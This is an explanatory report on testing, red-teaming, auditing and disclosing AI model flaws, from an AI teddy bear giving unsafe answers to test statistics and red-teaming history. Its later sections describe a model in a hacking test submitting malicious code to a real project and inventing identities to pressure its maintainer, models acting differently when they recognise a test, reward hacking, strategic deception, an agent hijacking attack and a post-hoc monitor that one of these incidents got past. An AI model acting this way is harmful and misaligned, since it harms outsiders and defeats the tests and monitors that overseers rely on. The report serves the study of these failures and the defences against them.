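# Finding and disclosing the flaws of AI models in order to prevent harm: testing, red-teaming, documentation and audits

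## Model flaws and the argument for finding them early

AI models fail in ways their builders did not intend and often did not foresee. A chatbot may cite a book that does not exist, or a search engine's summary may give a patient the wrong normal range for a blood test. Finding and disclosing these flaws has become a field of its own, with methods taken largely from safety engineering and software security. Companies test their own models, and academics, consumer groups and government institutes test them too, some before release and some after. The argument for this work is that people who know how a model fails can keep the failure from hurting anyone.

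### From a test to a safer toy

Kumma is a $99 plush bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. It talks with children using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested four AI toys, including Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Walker reported in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that the bear brought up matches, knives and sex soon after testers started talking to it. Combs (2025) reported that Kumma explained how to light a match and discussed explicit sexual topics in depth in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes.

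After PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking a rule against sexualising minors, which may be part of why sales stopped, according to Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*. Two weeks later the news agency AFP found Kumma on FoloToy's website again at the old price. The bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy says that before it gradually brought the toys back, it had tightened the limits on what they may discuss and enforced them in its cloud service, where users cannot change them. PIRG then tested Kumma again and found it "better behaved".

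After that change, the bear is less likely to tell a child how to strike a match. But the evidence for this comes from the company that sells the bear, and a "better behaved" bear could still give a fair number of bad answers.

Two companies with different powers needed to know about the flaw. OpenAI was the developer, the organisation that trains a model or substantially extends it. FoloToy was the deployer, which puts a model to use, often without having built it. OpenAI's email about the suspension called FoloToy "this developer", because the industry uses the word loosely for anyone who writes software on top of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter sense. A developer can retrain the model, which may benefit every product that runs on it. FoloToy could not retrain GPT-4o, but it could filter the model's inputs and outputs or stop selling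 its product. A consumer group can only ask a company to act, but a regulator, meaning a public authority with legal powers over a product or its maker, can order it to.

### The vocabulary

The terms come from several professions and are not fully consistent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system for reporting flaws, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be written down, like OpenAI's rule about minors, or taken for granted, like the expectation that a teddy bear should not teach fire-lighting. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of flaw that recurs across models, such as invented facts or flattery of the user.

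The same paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first word and security professionals use the second. As Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings, which often include an adversary. Kumma's talk of matches was a hazard. A security flaw that lets a stranger take over someone's account is a vulnerability, and in practice it may also be a hazard. Khlaaf also distinguishes a hazard from a risk, which combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. In one worked example, the hazard is a language model whose output is biased for or against some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and puts the likelihood between one in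 a thousand and one in ten.

Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that they differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts near misses. The definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and of the EU's AI Act require that harm has happened. California's law mostly does too, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Accounts of Kumma, the AI teddy bear, differ on whether children were involved. According to the AI-generated summary on the OECD's page *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), the toy gave its instructions to children, but in Walker's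 report the listeners were adult testers. If only testers heard the bear, it breached OpenAI's policy but harmed no child, which makes the case an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition and a near miss under those that require harm.

The activities also need to be distinguished. Evaluation is the broadest term, and Brundage and colleagues apply it to anything that measures or describes the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Red-teaming is an open-ended search in which people or programs try to make the system fail. PIRG's testers were red-teaming when they introduced a sexual topic to see how Kumma would respond. An audit systematically examines evidence to give assurance that a claim is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. FoloToy's "audit" was a review of its own work, which should reassure parents less than an outsider's review would.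 Documentation records a model's purpose, test results and limitations. Disclosure means telling people about a flaw they don't know about, sometimes starting with the company that can fix it and informing the public only later.

### Hard cases

People can disagree about whether an implicit policy exists, because nobody wrote it down. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value choices that others may dispute. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed defining a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set by a model's design. This definition is easier to apply because a tester can compare the behaviour with a document, but it also lets the developer set the standard by which its own model is judged.

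A model that invents a citation has a flaw by Longpre and colleagues' definition, because readers assume that a cited work exists and the invention breaks that implicit policy. The rival definition is less clear on this case because its "scope" includes a model's known limitations. A developer who lists invented references among them has arguably made the behaviour expected, which is a poor result for a reader who trusted the reference. Cattell and colleagues are more convincing about single errors. Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so a report of one missed spam email is of very little use to the vendor. A report becomes useful when it describes a pattern or a reliable way to produce the error, though a single error can be enough if it is very grave.

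Names that a language model invents can spread widely. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced react-codeshift, a software package that did not exist, to a language model that had combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Instructions to install it had spread from one batch of AI-written files to 237 code repositories, almost entirely by copying, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were reading the files and trying to follow the instructions.

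Flattery is harder to classify, because a flattering reply need not be false. A model that praises a weak business plan pleases the person who wrote it, and a deployer may count the longer conversation as a success. PIRG's testers saw similar behaviour when Kumma took up a sexual topic they had raised, made it more graphic and added others. Engadget linked the bear's eagerness to GPT-4o's known tendency to flatter. At least two developers treat flattery, technically called sycophancy, as a defect. Anthropic listed it under "misalignment-related attitude biases" in a May 2025 report on its Claude Opus 4 model, and OpenAI tried to reduce it in GPT-5.

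A model can be dangerous even when its answers are correct. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to draw hazardous information out of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. VentureBeat reported that the model could bring together published literature on modifying and creating biological threats. Khlaaf's account of safety fits this case well, since safety engineers ask what harm a system can do while it meets its specification. The knowledge is a capability, and any flaw lies in a missing or inadequate safeguard. OpenAI accordingly left the knowledge in the model and added safeguards. One was a monitor with a recall of 84% on weapons-related content, which means that it misses 16 of every 100 such items.

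From then on, testers could look for flaws in the safeguards. In the summer of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some of the weaknesses involved settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by fixing the product's configuration, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its classifiers.

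A model can also do well on average and badly for one group. Suppose it answers correctly for 97% of a majority that makes up 95% of users, and for 60% of everyone else. The overall score is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 95%, so a buyer who sees only that number has no reason to suspect a problem. Google's AI summaries in search had a similar flaw. They gave normal ranges for liver tests without regard to age, sex or ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Cattell and colleagues add a variant in which an independent auditor has confirmed that a model is unbiased and somebody later finds a bias against a group the auditor never examined. They also warn that the complaint may itself rest on a skewed sample, and an outsider may be unable to tell.

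### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the case for finding and disclosing flaws has six premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. *Testers can find flaws before the flaws do harm.* This fails if the serious ones appear only after release, in conditions that nobody thought to test.
2. *Test results predict behaviour in use.* A model that behaves one way under test and another way with its users would refute it.
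3. *People can mitigate a flaw once they know of it*, by changing the model, the product or its use so that harm becomes less likely or less severe. It would be false if fixes merely pushed the failure into the next wording of the question.
4. *Accurate information reaches those able to act.* Reports that go to the wrong company, or arrive too vague to use, would defeat this.
5. *Those people act on it.* They may not, if a launch date or a competitor regularly outweighs the warning.
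6. *Disclosure prevents more harm than it enables.* The reverse holds if attackers exploit what they read faster than anyone can repair it.

All six are matters of degree, and a little arithmetic helps to see how they combine. Let H be the harm that a model's flaws would do if nobody looked for them. Let p₁ to p₅ be the share of that harm still within reach of prevention after each of the first five steps, measured each time against what the previous step left. With E for the harm that disclosure enables, and the cost of testing set aside, the net benefit is

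p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × H − E.

If every share is 80%, the product is about 33%. Two-thirds of the harm happens anyway, although no single step looks weak.

An engineering argument supports looking for flaws early. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, whereas hardware components fail at random. A systematic failure has a definite cause and goes away only when somebody changes the design or something else that produced it. Such a flaw is already present at release, so a tester who finds the right input can see it before a customer does. Anthropic found a flaw of this kind before releasing Claude Opus 4. Early versions would help plan terrorist attacks if prompted, and the company discovered that it had accidentally left a dataset out of training. Restoring the dataset largely solved the problem, Fortune (2025) reported, although Anthropic did not think the omission was the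 sole cause and needed several other changes to its training as well.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that tests cover only the failures somebody anticipated, and that release brings unanticipated attacks and uses. They add that failures can be hard to spot even then, citing an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

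Kumma illustrates two reasons a test may not predict how a product will behave. A tester who chatted with each toy for five minutes might have missed some of the worst responses. And after FoloToy replaced GPT-4o with the Coze chatbot, the earlier results described a version of the toy that was no longer on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

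Developers can fix some flaws quickly. In July 2025 a team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

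Google responded to the liver-test problem by removing the summaries only for the phrases that The Guardian's journalists had flagged. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly reworded queries could still bring up a summary. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple went further in January 2025, suspending its AI-generated news alerts and promising improvements after complaints about false headlines that seemed to come from news organisations' own apps. Suspending a feature protects readers only while it is off, because it doesn't change the model.

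Reports of a flaw may not reach everyone who needs them. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve channels for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The same problem arose on a small scale when Kumma changed chatbots, because a warning sent only to OpenAI would no longer have reached the company whose model was answering the children.

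An outside tester's warning does not bind the developer. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 after finding more strategic deception in it than in any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic later released the finished model under stricter safety protocols than any of its predecessors, Fortune reported. The decision was Anthropic's throughout. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in this arrangement, because the company that judges whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on capability and speed.

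Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends a great deal on the order of events. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, so they designed their system to keep no reports. Eriksen registered the name of the invented software package, react-codeshift, on 14 January 2026 and left the package empty before writing about it. Anyone else could have claimed the name first and filled the package with malicious code. After a first-day burst of automatic downloads, the package kept receiving between one and four requests a day, which Eriksen took to be from AI agents following the copied instructions. By the time the article appeared, attackers could no longer claim react-codeshift, but the article did explain the method, which they could still use with other invented names that nobody had registered.

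## Testing for failures that are already known

Once a failure is known, people can write a test for it and run that test on every new model. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers feed a program inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought it to language software in 2020 with CheckList, a method for building suites of behavioural tests. The tester lists the abilities a system needs and writes several kinds of test case for each. Some are simple questions with a known answer. Others alter a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing a person's name, or in a way that should change it in a known direction.

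### Building the test

The tester starts by describing the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it happened. For example, "the model names a work that does not exist when a user asks for a source" is usable, while "the model makes things up" is too vague. The tester could describe flattery as the model dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason, and unequal error rates as the model getting the same questions wrong more often when one group of people asks them than when another does.

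A tester can write the cases by hand or have another model generate them, but each case should isolate the behaviour being tested. A test for flattery needs questions that the model answers correctly when nobody objects, because otherwise a change of answer might be a correction. A test for unequal errors needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue that indicates the person's group. Even then, a name can hint at age or class as well as sex or religion, so a difference in error rates between two names may have more than one cause.

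The scoring rule is easy to get wrong. One widely used flattery test asks a model a question and then replies "Are you sure?" Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, noticed that the test's original scorer looked for apologetic language and could not detect whether the answer had changed. It would have counted a model as a flatterer for apologising for the confusion and then repeating its correct answer. They added a language model as a second grader to check the answer.

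The rule must also cover refusals. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, point out that many fairness audits discard refusals as missing data. Such audits would miss unequal treatment when a safety filter blocks one group's requests more often than another's.

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Testers therefore run each case several times and report a rate for each group and each condition. Vladimirova and colleagues show that a single overall rate can hide differences between conditions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for stereotyped language about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women. They varied the occupation, the wording, the random seed, the sampling settings and the kind of text they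 asked for, for a total of 3,200 combinations. The model's rate of stereotyped keywords exceeded 5% for every group when it continued a story, but stayed below 5% for every group when it wrote a personnel memo. Two auditors using a 5% limit could therefore test the model correctly and reach opposite conclusions, if one used only stories and the other only memos. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes such a rate also publish a "fairness card" giving the prompts, settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals behind it.

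### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes all n cases in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, so the model could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million uses.

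The bound is looser for small groups. If 5% of the test cases concern a minority, 3,000 trials without a failure include only 150 for that minority, and the bound for it is 3/150, or 2%. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of face-analysis software, avoided this problem by using photographs balanced by sex and skin type.

A failure with probability p appears at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester with 1,000 cases will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure more than a third of the time, and a tester with 100 cases will miss it about nine times in ten. The same formula applies to customers, so an office that sends a model 1,000 requests a day would meet such a failure on about 63% of days.

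Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are really 100 prompts run 30 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the prompt. The tester then has only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%. The second calculation has the same problem. Suppose each user asks a single question 1,000 times, and one user in a thousand has a question on which the model always fails. That user sees 1,000 failures and the other 999 see none, so the chance that a given user sees a failure is 0.1% instead of 63%.

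Unrepresentative test cases are a worse problem, because no formula corrects for them. A tester who asks 3,000 questions in English learns very little about the failure rate in Welsh, and asking more questions in English won't help.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports data on how repeated trials behave in practice. The team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

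The team began with embarrassing AI errors that people had shared on social media and sorted the skills involved into categories. It then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. Four people attempted each question without a calculator or a search engine, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. Each remaining question has three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture while testing the same skill, making 136 families of four questions.

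Eighteen models answered every question six times, and another language model marked the answers against a reference. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest of the eighteen, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the stricter measure.

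A small gap between models on a single try can become a large one when a job requires the model to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points below when a model had to succeed on all sixteen tries. Scores also depend on the reasoning effort setting. On the stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest, so a score is hard to interpret without the setting.

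GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score was 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row in 0.978⁴, or 91.5%, of cases, but the measured figure was 97.5%. Most of its errors therefore came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, and the testers learned very little by asking those again.

Testers learned more from new wordings than from repeated runs of the same wording. If the four questions in a family were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra should have passed about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of families, which is close to the 92.4% it achieved. Failing one question in a family barely predicted failing the next. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions produced 11 failures between them, so a tester who had written only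 those three would have reported a much better result. With a budget of sixteen runs, it is therefore usually better to run sixteen wordings once each than four wordings four times each. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because across all the models about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others.

An average can hide a model's weakness in one skill, as well as its weakness on particular wordings. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the families overall, but 81.5% of those on reasoning and language and 30.5% of those on vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of vision, found that GPT-6 Astra did better overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but was worse at perceiving colour. Eight models, run three times each, all failed the same 16% of the benchmark's items.

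Models also tend to fail for the same reasons. When five or more models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, a median of 80% of the failures shared a single cause. A company that trusts two models whenever they agree should therefore expect some shared mistakes. A flaw found in one developer's model is also a good test case for other developers' models.

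These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Their exam is therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. On the final starting questions, a single person was right only 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked people the same question twice to check their consistency. In the larger pool of candidate questions, one concerned an event that had never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. The exam is better evidence that single-try averages hide unreliability than of how often a given customer will encounter it.

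### An attack during a test

Many models now work as agents on tasks that take hours, and their conduct is harder to predict from a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

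UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a count also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was partly to blame, because in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But UK AISI says a model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

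Three months later, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presented a study of why it happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe the study in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The researchers replayed the event in simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's transcript with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a program supplied plausible replies in place of the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

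After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still carried out the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would hurt someone. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models.

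Questionnaires can miss this kind of failure. Mythos 5 would have done well on one that set out the facts and asked whether the attack was acceptable, but it behaved differently in the middle of a long task. Only a test that put it in that situation could have measured this behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built such a test. They generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

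| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

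Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while each OpenAI model did worse than the one before. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on its attack rate at 1%. But those runs reused the same 100 scenarios, and if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the bound is nearer 3%. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because, when the model held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and those could be absent when someone uses it.

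### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models may have improved less than the table suggests. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search that text for mentions of a possible test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as people intend, in only 2% of runs. This was much more common in the later Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, since the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. If so, the test understates how often they would attack in other settings.

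Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained the correct statement that its tool outputs were fabricated. It might have been more careful with real people, in which case 32% is an overestimate, but its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding bad behaviour whenever a model has written that nothing around it is real. The original incident supports their advice. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as a simulated character, and when questioned later, it often justified this by pointing to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal, real-world traffic showed a model treating its situation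 as a simulation. A model can therefore make the same mistake in real use, where its actions can hurt people.

Anthropic met a similar problem when it investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It then built a replica exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. Both sets of figures can be right, because the scenarios and the definitions of misbehaviour differ. But customers who saw only one set would reach very different conclusions about how far to trust Opus 5 with a difficult task, depending on which set it was.

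### Automated auditors

AISI ran its 100 scenarios on a version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another. An auditor model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the software tools. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. This makes it easy to produce hundreds of long, varied cases, but the results depend partly on the auditor's choices.

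Slater and colleagues measured how large that part can be by using GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5 to audit two coding agents. They tested the agents for flattery, obeying harmful instructions and reward hacking, which here meant cheating on a programming task that had no honest solution. Judges scored each run from 1 to 10, and most conditions had 20 runs. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did.

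The researchers then varied what the auditor could read. With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the average was originally 4.8. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could consult a real codebase and rose to 9.1 when the auditor could instead read transcripts of the target taking a related test. Most of the same rise occurred when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing that test, so the transcripts were not the main cause. This was presumably because the abstract explained how to set up a situation in which cheating was tempting. The effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms.

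The study found no consistent effect of either resource on flattery. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok 4.5's from 3.4 to 5.0, though with 20 runs per condition some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, a developer could choose an auditor and background documents that make its model look good, perhaps without meaning to. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot before relying on any one.

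### More realistic tests and monitoring after release

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, an obvious remedy is to make the test look more like ordinary work, for example by adding a codebase. In the two reward-hacking comparisons where Grok 4.5 was the auditor, doing so raised the judges' realism ratings by more than a point, and the measured cheating fell. Models may cheat less when the work looks real, in which case the earlier scores were too high, or the codebase may have confined the auditor to situations where cheating was harder to provoke, in which case the new scores are too low. Slater and colleagues could not tell which, and a tester who adds realism may not know whether the result has become more accurate.

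More realistic tests can also be less safe, for example when they include an open internet connection. After the July incident, UK AISI decided that its testers must justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Its simulations still need improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

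Monitoring after release uses real cases, so it avoids the problem of unrepresentative ones. But it finds failures later than testing does, and only if the monitor works. Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents to see which would have caught them. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

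Searching old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. The company later found its fourth incident in that group. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The company has since added the exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Before the incidents, it had never tried a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

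## Red-teaming to find failures not yet known

Red-teamers look for gaps like the one in Anthropic's hacking tests. They start with a goal, such as getting a model to give dangerous advice, and choose each move after reading the model's last reply, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by experts from many countries, testers' ability to adapt to the particular system is a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks.

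Fixed prompts and human red-teaming can give different results for the same safeguard. Using a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic had found that a model produced less toxic text if it first read 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. When Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack the model in conversation for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, the samples made no discernible difference. The fixed prompts may have been too easy a test.

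### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from that game through American simulations of the Soviet Union to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. Two studies from 2022 applied red-teaming to chatbots on a large scale, one with human attackers and the other with a language model as the attacker.

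Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one trained with human feedback to be harmless. Showing workers two replies at each turn doubled the chance of catching a bad one, and their choice of the more harmful reply gave Anthropic data for training safer models. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful.

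On an automatic measure of harm, the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant type generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful, but it tended to stay harmless by evading the question.

Even a search this large covered the possible attacks unevenly. About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models' training data included Python programs. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowd's data. Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as success. When three of them re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect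 agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a language model in place of human attackers. The model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer. The team then trained the model by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The rate rose largely because the model kept finding the same weakness, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a red team has learned.

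People and programs also write different kinds of test questions. In an earlier study, 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first machine-written batch. Some of the inoffensive machine-written questions still drew offensive answers. Others led the chatbot to give out real hospital phone numbers as its own, a failure few people would have thought to test for.

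A public exercise followed in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes with models whose names the organisers had hidden, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether that was a failure. In their analysis, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary prompting. For example, a user who confidently states a false belief may get the model to agree without trying to trick it.

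*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual meaning in security, because the tester need not play an attacker. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), so any legal duty to red-team now comes from other laws.

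### How an exercise runs

The red team first settles the scope with the host, the organisation whose system it will attack. In security work, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), the two sides agree on the goals, the threat model, the rules of engagement and what the team will report. A threat model states who might cause harm and what means they have. A state intelligence agency calls for different tests than a teenager with a free account. Rules of engagement limit what the testers may do. UK AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 lacked an important rule, because nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone.

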